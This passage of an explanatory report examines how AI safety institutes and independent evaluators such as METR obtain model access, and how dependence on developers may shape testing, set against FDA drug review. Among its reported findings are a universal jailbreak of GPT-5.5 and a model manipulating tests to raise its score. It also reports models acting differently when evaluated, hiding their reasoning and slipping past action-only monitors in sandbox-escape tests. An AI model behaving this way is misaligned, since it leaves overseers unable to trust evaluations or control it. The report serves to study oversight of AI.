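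## How AI safety institutes get access to the models they test

A sponsor must give the FDA its trial data before it can sell a drug in the United States. An AI developer in the United States or Britain can release a model that no government has tested. Each country has an AI safety institute, but neither institute can order a company to hand over a model.

Taxpayers fund both institutes and developers pay them no fees, so the worry about the FDA's income doesn't apply to them. But the institutes may lack access to a model before its release, to a version without safeguards, to the model's written reasoning, or to the company's internal documents. Developers decide how much of this access to allow.

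Institutes depend most on developers for access to closed models, which companies run on their own computers, especially those not yet released. Once a model is released, an institute can pay to use it like any other customer, but it gets the version with safeguards. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can download the model and test it without permission.

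### The British and American institutes

The two governments announced their institutes in November 2023, around the time of the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted. The British institute grew out of a taskforce the government had announced in April. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the two with a Japanese institute founded a few months later. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their main work was evaluation, which means giving a model tasks to find out what it can do, including in hacking and chemical and biological misuse.

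The British institute was much better funded from the start. In 2024 it had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. The American institute still gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The American budget is slightly more than two FDA application fees at 2026 rates.

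The British institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence." *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still don't follow the order. By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its agreements with developers predate that change.

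The American center's mandate has changed too. It is now meant to be industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This resembles the FDA's "dual roles" of adviser and reviewer. The conflict is milder because the center does not approve models, but being industry's contact in government gives it an extra reason to stay on good terms with industry.

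### Who directs the American center

The center has had no permanent leader since July 2026. In April its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job within days. According to a Washington Post account relayed in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Syzov, 2026), officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, a developer the administration was fighting with. The administration seems to have objected to Anthropic in particular, not to hiring from industry in general.

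His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST is now also the center's acting director.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a reported plan to move three of the center's senior officials. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, the center's parent department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. ABC News reports that critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the tech industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money.

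Neither prediction has come true so far, but the arrangement shows a limit of funding oversight with taxes. Although the center doesn't need developers' money, its budget and leadership depend on an administration that may want to help those developers or punish one of them.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, much as drug companies came to support more money for the FDA. OpenAI's support isn't evidence of capture, and better testing could benefit the public. But a company risks less by supporting a tester that can't block its products.

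### What developers have agreed to

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements in August 2024. According to the government-technology outlet MeriTalk, CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The agreements let the government test models before release and keep studying them afterward. By that May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that developers still had not released. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. NIST says developers "frequently" provide models with some or all safeguards removed, which suggests that they don't always do so.

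Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who asks an ordinary model for help turning a pathogen into a weapon will probably get a refusal. The refusal shows that the safeguard worked that time, but not what the model could have explained. That ability matters if somebody gets around the safeguard or steals the model. Testers therefore need a version without safeguards to measure what the model can do, and the ordinary version to measure how well the safeguards work.

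NIST's announcement doesn't cover who owns the results, how long the testers get with a model, or whether a developer can object to publication, all of which would help outsiders judge the tests. Such omissions are common in AI testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when developers let outside assessors see nonpublic information, it is usually under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

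Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such assessments. At the lower levels, assessors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly concern a particular system. At the highest level, assessors could rule out any serious deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the first level, and the top two aren't yet feasible. The paper is about private auditors, but the scale is also useful for government testers. If an institute cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one the company later released, its result applies only to the version it was given.

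The FDA also relies on evidence from companies, but it can withhold approval if a sponsor won't supply more. An AI safety institute that asks for more evidence can rely only on its agreement with the developer and the developer's goodwill.

### A testing framework the public can't read

In June 2026 Trump set up a second route for government testing. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. It has three parts:

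- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model."
- If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government can work together to choose those partners.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through the head of NIST, so the order doesn't put CAISI in charge. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected the assessments might build on CAISI's evaluations, and in October Reuters described CAISI as having a role in the framework.

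The 30 days are a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. An earlier plan proposed a 90-day review, according to the legal-news service Mondaq. The developer starts the process by asking whether its model is covered.

The White House finished its framework for testing AI models by the August deadline. It still hadn't published the text on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework itself isn't classified, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft.

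More than a dozen companies discussed the framework at a closed White House meeting on August 4. Gao (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the framework covers only closed models. Trump's advisers told the companies that the government would not, for now, seek these voluntary tests for models with published weights. The government could download those models after release, but so could everyone else, and nobody can recall downloaded copies.

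The drug-fee negotiations, with their published minutes and draft, look fairly open by comparison. The public can't see how much access AI companies have agreed to give or what the government may reveal afterward. There are good reasons to keep some AI tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass a published one, but they don't explain why these terms are secret too.

The order defines a covered model only by its hacking ability and contains no reference to biological weapons, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking might never qualify. The unpublished framework could go further than the order required. If it doesn't, American government testing for this danger before release depends mainly on CAISI's separate agreements, which cover biosecurity and chemical weapons.

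### What happens if a company declines

Under the order, a company can decline the review without breaking any rule. Trump specified that the section on testing does not authorize a mandatory license or advance clearance for new models. A commentator in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* says Congress has passed no law that would allow such a requirement, and doubts that the voluntary review will matter much unless Congress links it to government contracts or export approvals.

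Other observers think refusing could hurt a company. Mondaq suggests that companies could find it close to mandatory in practice to take part, because refusing risks national security scrutiny and damage to their reputation. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that the White House was running a system of "soft compliance." In her view, a company can't really refuse to cooperate once the White House has decided its model is a security risk.

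Two events in June 2026 support her view. The Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department lifted the restriction by the end of the month, after the commerce secretary said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans, Syzov reports. Around the same time, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, each of whom officials had to approve.

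These cases show that the government can keep a model off the market, but not that it punishes companies for refusing tests, since there is no public evidence that either company had refused one. The Commerce Department and the White House hold that power, and officials have published no standard for using it. Five Democratic senators complained that companies were getting shifting, improvised instructions and asked how the government evaluates models.

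Developers have their own reasons to want clearer rules. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the order sets no deadline for the government to respond to developers, and they have little scope to challenge a decision that a model is covered. As with the FDA's priority vouchers, this kind of process gives companies good reason to please the administration, whatever the tests find.

In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. As of November, his administration had not explained how it would check whether developers were complying.

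### What the European Commission can require

Developers that offer general-purpose models in the European Union have less choice. The Commission launched its AI Office in early 2024. The office does much of what a safety institute does and has its own safety unit, but Araujo and colleagues describe its mandate as far broader and stronger because it regulates the whole EU market. It is also publicly funded, with an initial €46.5 million to set it up.

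The EU's AI Act has required developers of these models to keep documentation and cooperate with regulators since August 2025. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine the companies behind them. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore owe up to

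€40 billion × 0.03 = €1.2 billion.

If a company declines to share a model, an American or British tester has to persuade it, while the European Commission can demand access and penalize a refusal.

A developer can still release a general-purpose model in Europe without waiting for the Commission to test or approve it. This makes the Commission's new powers closer to the FDA's powers over drugs already on sale than to its review of new ones. The Commission's powers are only four months old, and it needs skilled staff to test models well.

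In the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission to sell software that looks for tumors on a scan, but no agency has to approve a general model, even one that can discuss virology. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorized more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025, about three quarters of them in radiology. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions on these devices, and it can order recalls or withdraw authorization.

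The table compares the FDA, as a reviewer of new drugs, with the American center and the EU office. The British institute is in much the same position as the American center but has more money.

| | FDA drug review | US center (CAISI, now CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of funds | Company fees for 77% of the cost, taxes for the rest | Taxes | Public money |
| Right to data | Sponsors must submit trial data to get approval | None beyond what each developer agrees to | The Commission can demand documents and access to models |
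| Power to block a product | Yes, before it goes on sale | None of its own | No approval needed before release, but the Commission can restrict sale |
| Deadline | Goal of 6 or 10 months, plus 60 days for new molecular entities | None for reporting results; the federal framework offers up to 30 days' access | None for approval, since developers don't need it |
| Publication duty | Publishes reviews of approved drugs, but releases less about refusals | None in the order; the center has stopped publishing | No general duty to publish test results |

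### Who can check a biological test

Institutes that test for biological danger want to know how much a model would add to what a person could do without it. They can ask the model questions written by experts, compare how people do on harmless laboratory tasks with and without its help, and try to get past its safeguards. How much a model adds depends partly on the user, since one that teaches an expert nothing new might still help a beginner a lot.

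The institutes have published some of this work. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and released reports that covered biology, among other subjects. The British institute still publishes, and in the summer of 2026 it warned of deception and autonomous attacks by leading models. The American center has stopped publishing, and in August Congress began asking why, according to ABC News.

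Even a full report would leave out the exact questions and the model's most dangerous answers, because they could help someone planning an attack. Publishing the questions would also let developers train their models on them, which would ruin the test. These are better reasons for secrecy than a drug company usually has for hiding trial results.

Because access is limited, very few people can find a mistake in CAISI's tests. Other government experts can comment on its work through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. The developer can compare the result with its own tests, but it has an interest in the outcome. University researchers generally can't get the version of the model without safeguards, so they can't repeat the most important part of the test. Another government's institute may be the best outside check, provided the developer gives it access too.

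Drug review is much easier to check than AI testing for biological weapons risk, because researchers can count withdrawals, boxed warnings and reports of side effects. A biological attack would be extremely rare, so years without one would be little evidence that the tests were good. If an attack did happen, investigators might never learn whether a model had helped.

Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behavior, and that full access to their weights and training records does not solve this problem. A model might therefore do worse on a biology test than it would when helping a determined user.

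Still, an institute could reveal much more than the American center does now without publishing its biology questions or helping anyone build a weapon. It could publish which version of the model it tested, how many days it had, whether the developer had removed the safeguards, and whether the developer had asked for changes to the report.

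## How dependence on developers can affect AI testing

The American center has stopped publishing, so most public information about pressure on AI testers comes from elsewhere. Some of it concerns the British institute. Much of the rest comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). METR has been unusually open about its dealings with developers and, like the American and British government bodies, depends on their permission.

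There is a good deal of worry about this dependence, but the evidence consists of a few incidents and some disclosures by testers. Nobody seems to have compared AI tests done under different terms, although researchers have made similar comparisons across hundreds of drugs.

### Access to the version that people will use

In April 2026, experts at the British institute tried to get around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Within six hours they found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many kinds of forbidden request. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem. The company also said outside testing had confirmed that the launch version blocked all the serious hacking jailbreaks testers had verified. But the institute could not properly test that version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim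 that the fix worked.

The institute had no way to hold back GPT-5.5 until it had checked the fix. OpenAI wasn't necessarily hiding anything, since a technical fault or a lack of time would have left the same gap.

Testers have sometimes had better access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside testers of its o3 model, including the British and American institutes, had received both early versions and the final launch candidates. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. Early access gives a company time to fix what testers find, but each later change to the model makes the results a little less relevant to the version people will use.

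A developer could also weaken a model without telling the person testing it. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* describes Anthropic's plan to degrade Claude Fable 5's performance for people using it to develop advanced AI, in ways they could not see. Anthropic then said it was changing course. The plan was not aimed at safety testers, but some of them do similar work, and a tester who relied on the public version could easily have underestimated the model's abilities.

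In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) cite reports that developers limit what evaluators can learn about a model. They also argue that developers largely control what outsiders test, who does the testing and how much of the result becomes public. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a stake in the subject, but their description fits the incidents above fairly well.

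### Testing periods set by release dates

The FDA's time limit for reviewing a drug starts when the company applies, but an AI tester usually has to finish before a launch date the developer chose.

METR said in April 2025 that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, less than it had for o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. It expected that the models could score higher if testers tried harder to draw out their abilities. METR also reported that o3 tended to manipulate tests to improve its score. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. Kalkar and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* story from the same month, headlined "OpenAI Slashes AI Model Safety Testing Time," and say developers have demanded "razor-thin" turnaround times.

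Short tests probably favor the developer even if nobody intends it. Testers need time to find the instructions and tools that bring out a model's best performance, so a hurried test tends to make the model look less capable than it is. For example, a team that stopped after a few days might report that a model could not help with a step in growing a virus, when a better series of questions would have gotten the answer.

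It is therefore easier to see how haste could cause a mistake in AI testing than in drug review, where researchers still disagree about whether deadlines make reviewers miss dangers. The size of the effect is unknown, but testers could measure it fairly easily by repeating the same test after release, with several more weeks to work on it, and seeing how much the score rises.

### What testers may publish

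METR ran a pilot in February and March 2026 to assess the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without their makers' knowledge. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and to a wide range of confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four.

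The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements that had required METR to submit some evaluations for approval. But until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave the pilot without METR telling the public. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

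A process note in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is probably the best evidence so far that dependence on developers has changed what a tester publishes. METR says its work relies on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the pilot's rules and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

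METR stands by its conclusions, and careful authors often leave out weak claims. Losing the comparisons seems worse, because a reader deciding which of the four companies to trust, or a legislator deciding which one needs more attention, would want to know how they differed.

In one respect the note is better evidence than the inspector general's survey of FDA staff, because METR names the source of the pressure and describes its effect. But it comes from a single tester, which could easily be more honest or more cautious than others. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether anyone has softened or withheld a negative finding.

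### Payment by the company under test

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to look for dangerous behavior, test safeguards and assess whether the models do what people intend. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

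Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. When it announced this, it said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither source existed yet. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Because its staff rely on the tool, Accenture has a second reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

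Anthropic later said that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might still meet that standard if Anthropic's payments are small compared with Accenture's other income. The partnership is less than three months old, and there is no public evidence that it has led Accenture to soften a finding.

The worry about direct payment comes mostly from other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities and could try another agency if they didn't get the top rating. Kalkar and colleagues say this led agencies to give top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. Drug companies can't shop around, because only the FDA can approve their drugs. In this respect, the FDA's much-criticized fees look safer than letting an AI developer choose and pay its own evaluator.

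METR avoids the problem by refusing money from AI companies. It runs mainly on donations, which it doesn't accept from employees of the leading developers. METR says its supporters include the British institute and that a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It does accept large amounts of free model use from developers. A rich donor could pay for that use instead, but couldn't buy METR access to a model that OpenAI hasn't released.

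### Staff moves and social ties

No studies appear to have tracked AI testers as studies tracked FDA reviewers who moved into industry, so it is not known what share of testers go on to work for developers, or whether those who do were lenient beforehand. Some individuals have moved between developers and testing bodies. For example, Collin Burns, who briefly directed the American center, had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Transformer.

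Social ties are somewhat better documented. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some developers' staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes the disclosure and argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. An accountant who had dated or lived with people at a company they audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

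Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff. They worry about a "monoculture" in which both sides share ideas about which dangers matter. This is what Kwak calls cultural capture, and it could happen even if developers never offered evaluators jobs. An evaluator who learned the subject alongside a developer's employees might look hard for the dangers they all discuss but overlook others.

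The overlap can also help. Someone who has trained advanced models knows where to look for problems, just as a former FDA reviewer knows what can go wrong in a trial. Developers' staff and evaluators also share many concerns that developers' sales departments probably don't.

### Embedded assessors in autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to bring in outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team on October 15. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

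| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scope | Risk assessments, with access similar to an employee's | A scope agreed with each group |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | The groups publish independently |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
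| Delays | No general right to delay announced | OpenAI can request them |

EconoTimes (2026) reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* that Anthropic gave the METR team company equipment and a place to work. Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't block the team's reports. METR, a small nonprofit, now has a close view of two rival companies.

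OpenAI has the right to request a delay, though an assessor can refuse. A delay of a few weeks hardly matters for a study of long-term trends, but it could matter a great deal if the company released a model in the meantime.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR, and more limited rights to publish. These evaluators include SecureBio, which tests what models know about virology, while METR concentrates on whether people could lose control of AI agents. The evaluator with the most relevant expertise on biological weapons therefore has weaker terms than METR.

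The arrangement with METR produced its first major results on November 5. METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and had interviewed about fifteen employees (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these details). At 40 hours a week, that comes to

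2.5 × 11 × 40 = 1,100 hours.

That is about as much work as the FDA put into two to nine typical meetings with drug companies in 2001.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, although it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is believable, and removing the evidence may even be good for safety, but the public then has to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

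METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Those rights mattered because METR had read a private version of a report that Anthropic published in August. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the private version put the central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

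Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. He wrote this in September, before METR published its results. Those results weaken his conclusion that METR can't be a meaningful check, but his point about access still holds.

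### What a critical report could cost

A tester can worry about losing access without being threatened. How much the tester worries depends on how likely a critical report is to end the relationship and how valuable future access is. The calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose access to a developer's models is worth v a year, and the tester values each year at a fraction d of the year before. Starting from next year, all future access is worth

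dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv/(1 − d).

If publishing a critical report raises the chance of losing that access by q, the expected loss is

q × dv/(1 − d).

With q = 0.25, d = 0.8 and v = 1, this gives

0.25 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 1,

or one year's access. A tester who thought the report would do less good than a year of testing would have a reason to tone it down.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If q is only 0.05, the loss falls to a fifth of a year. If d rises to 0.9, the loss more than doubles, to 2.25 years. A tester who plans further ahead has more to lose, even though patience is usually a good quality in a public body. A legal right to access, such as the European Commission now has, sets q to zero because the developer could not end access in response to a report, though it could still be slow and unhelpful.

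A tester who tones down a report to keep access isn't necessarily being selfish. The tester might sincerely believe that the public gains more from another year of access than from one blunt paragraph, and could be right. But readers can't tell that the tester made this trade, so they may take a mild report as evidence that the model is safe.

The formula leaves out some things that would make a tester bolder. Expelling a critic would embarrass a developer that had publicly promised independent evaluation. People would also stop trusting a tester's reports if they learned it had held back criticism.

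### Unwelcome findings

Some testers have criticized a developer and kept their access. After METR complained about how little time it had to test o3, OpenAI worked with it on tests of GPT-5 in August 2025 and made it an embedded assessor the following year. The British institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in April 2026, and by December it had tested two newer OpenAI models with their safeguards off.

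These cases suggest that q can be quite low, at least for criticism of this kind. But they may understate q, because testers who expected to lose access would have been more likely to keep quiet, and there would be no record of the criticism they withheld.

In December, the British institute published another finding that developers presumably didn't welcome, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that, when asked, they can better control what their reasoning reveals. In tests where researchers told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute added that other methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. A finding about leading models in general gives any one company less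 reason to retaliate than a finding about its own product.

Agreement with a developer is weaker evidence of independence. Also in December, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The result was alarming, but it supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking. The institute would have published it whether it was independent or anxious to please OpenAI. The same is true of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

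METR's estimate that Anthropic was moving twice as fast made national news, including in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The estimate is a weaker test of METR's independence than it might seem, because Amodei had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

A better example is a disagreement that METR published the same day. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A tester mainly concerned with keeping its access could easily have left this out, since the two sides agreed about the overall risk.

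METR had also made any outside influence easier to spot in an earlier review. In May 2026, it published both its original review of another Anthropic report and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026). It expected Anthropic to revise the report along the lines the update described. Readers could compare the two reviews and judge whether METR had changed its mind for good reasons.

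Researchers could assess a tester's independence more directly by having the tester and the developer each record a risk rating before seeing the other's. Over several years, the researchers could see how often these initial ratings differed and whether the tester's published ratings tended to move toward the developer's.

### Where the comparison with drug review fails

A drug company can't sell a new drug in the United States without FDA review. If it dislikes the FDA's questions, it can't go to another agency, so the FDA can ask for another trial and wait. The FDA may depend on the industry as a whole, but it hardly depends on any one company. An AI developer may be free to skip a voluntary test, so its testers depend more on its cooperation.

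An AI tester can depend heavily on a single developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023. Three covered models with published weights from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, and METR did those without the companies' involvement. The other 12 were partnerships, and all covered models from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's models appear in nine of the 15. Without OpenAI's cooperation, METR could still have tested some of those models after release, but with less access and too late to affect the launch.

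Another difference from drug review is that companies have less reason to capture an AI tester. In Stigler's theory, an industry captures a regulator to use its power, and a tester that can't block a product has little power to use. A developer might simply ignore it. But companies still have some reason to want a friendly tester, because a favorable report may help a developer win customers or persuade legislators that voluntary testing is enough.

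Control over publication also matters more in AI testing than in drug review. If the FDA refuses a drug, patients are protected from it even if the agency keeps its reasons secret. A voluntary AI test protects people only if someone acts on the result. If a developer removes a finding before publication, customers, legislators and other researchers can't act on it, though the developer still can, and sometimes that will be enough.

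The more reassuring studies of drug review may not apply to AI. Olson found little sign that the fees made drugs riskier after accounting for faster review, but the reviewers in her study could demand data from every company and refuse any drug. Her result is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a company can withhold the data and sell the product anyway.

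## Ways to make reviewers less dependent on those they review

The FDA depends on drug companies for money and for their agreement to the terms of review, while AI testers depend on developers mainly for access, so a remedy that suits one may do little for the other. Few of the proposals have been properly tried.

### Paying for drug review from taxes

Congress could stop charging drug companies for review and pay for it instead. In *NCHR Written Comments on the Reauthorization of PDUFA* (2025), the National Center for Health Research says it wishes Congress gave the FDA enough money for the agency's essential work. The center is a think tank that takes no money from makers of medical products.

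User fees paid for $1.36 billion of drug review in fiscal 2025, when Congress gave the whole agency $3.52 billion. Replacing the fees would have meant raising the agency's public funding by

$1.36 billion ÷ $3.52 billion ≈ 39%.

That is about $4 per American, so the country could easily afford it, but getting Congress to keep paying would be harder. *Reforming the Prescription Drug User Fee Program* (Ziaks, Schwartz and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the program but keeping the fees. Their reason, according to *Yale experts urge reforming* (Hayes, 2025), is that the FDA was losing staff in large layoffs while budget proposals called for further cuts. Their co-author Reshma Ramachandran, a Yale physician, told a Senate committee that an estimated 21% of the agency's workforce had left or been fired (*Written Testimony of Reshma Ramachandran*, 2025). If Congress replaced the fees and later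 cut the budget, patients could wait as long for new drugs as they did in the 1980s.

Public funding might not make drugs much safer, either. Olson found little link between the fees and side effects after accounting for faster review, and regulators in several countries rush before holidays regardless of their formal deadlines. The main benefit would be that the FDA would no longer need a deal with industry every five years to keep its staff.

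A different fee structure might also restore some public trust. In May 2025, Grace Graham, an FDA deputy commissioner, said the agency was considering one for that reason (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA deputy commissioner hints at potential changes to PDUFA*). The deal the FDA reached a year later trims the fees, but the agency still relies on them.

### Keeping the fees but changing the goals

Congress could also keep the fees but set the review goals itself. The European Medicines Agency works roughly this way, charging companies fees and following legal deadlines without negotiating them every five years. It and the FDA usually reach the same decisions, so adopting the European approach might not change many approvals, but it could change how FDA staff spend their time. Ramachandran argues that the negotiated commitments reward short reviews, more contact with companies and flexible standards,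 and that they should instead measure safety and effectiveness for patients.

The leukemia drug gemtuzumab shows what can happen to work that has no goal date. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in May 2000 and required a follow-up trial, but left the design to the company. The trial didn't start until 2004. Researchers stopped it early because it had shown no benefit and some patients had died from the drug's toxicity. Pfizer agreed to withdraw the drug in 2010. An FDA official told Herder that a promising new drug is likely to get priority over the plan for a follow-up study.

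Herder proposes using the review deadline as leverage. The FDA's six-month goal would apply to a drug seeking accelerated approval only if the company had a clearly defined follow-up study by the time it met the agency to discuss the study, at least six weeks before the goal date. He would also give the staff who monitor drugs after approval more fee money and more say over warnings and withdrawals. The divisions that review new drugs currently make those decisions.

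A company that wanted a quick answer would then have good reason to design the study early. But seriously ill patients could wait longer for a useful drug while the company and the FDA argued about a trial. Congress took a milder step in December 2022. By the day it approves a drug, the FDA must now set the conditions of any follow-up study it requires, but it may require no study if it publishes its reasons.

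### Pooled funds for AI evaluators

When an AI developer pays for an evaluation, it usually chooses the evaluator too. Kalkar and colleagues propose separating the two through a compulsory fund, which would work like this:

1. An oversight body decides which organizations are qualified to evaluate AI systems.
2. A separately governed administrator collects fees from developers, on a sliding scale.
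3. Qualified organizations bid for each job by submitting a plan of their tests and the information they need.
4. The administrator picks one. The developer can object only if it documents a conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications.
5. The administrator pays as the evaluator completes agreed stages, whatever the findings.

Part of the fund would be a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

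None of the models that Kalkar and colleagues cite quite matches this design. American public companies must pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors, but each company still hires its own auditor. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on its platforms, but the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is perhaps closest. The US government and carmakers fund it jointly, and independent committees judge the research, but carmakers don't have to wait for its studies before they launch a new car.

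Speed could be a serious problem for an AI fund. Leading developers release a model about every two months on average, so an administrator who took a month to compare bids would use half the time between releases. The administrator could avoid some of the delay by approving evaluators in advance and assigning them in rotation. The fund would also need several institutions that don't exist yet.

Even a well-run fund would remove only one of the reasons evaluators have to please developers. An evaluator whose payment is guaranteed could still worry about losing access, which is why Kalkar and colleagues also want an arbitrator who can make binding decisions in disputes over information.

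### Whether AI institutes should charge fees

Kalkar and colleagues cite PDUFA as a model for making companies pay for verification. Fees did bring the FDA reviewers, and the American AI testing center could use more staff. Matching the British institute's budget would take roughly $70 million a year on top of the center's present $10 million. If the five developers with American testing agreements shared that equally, each would owe

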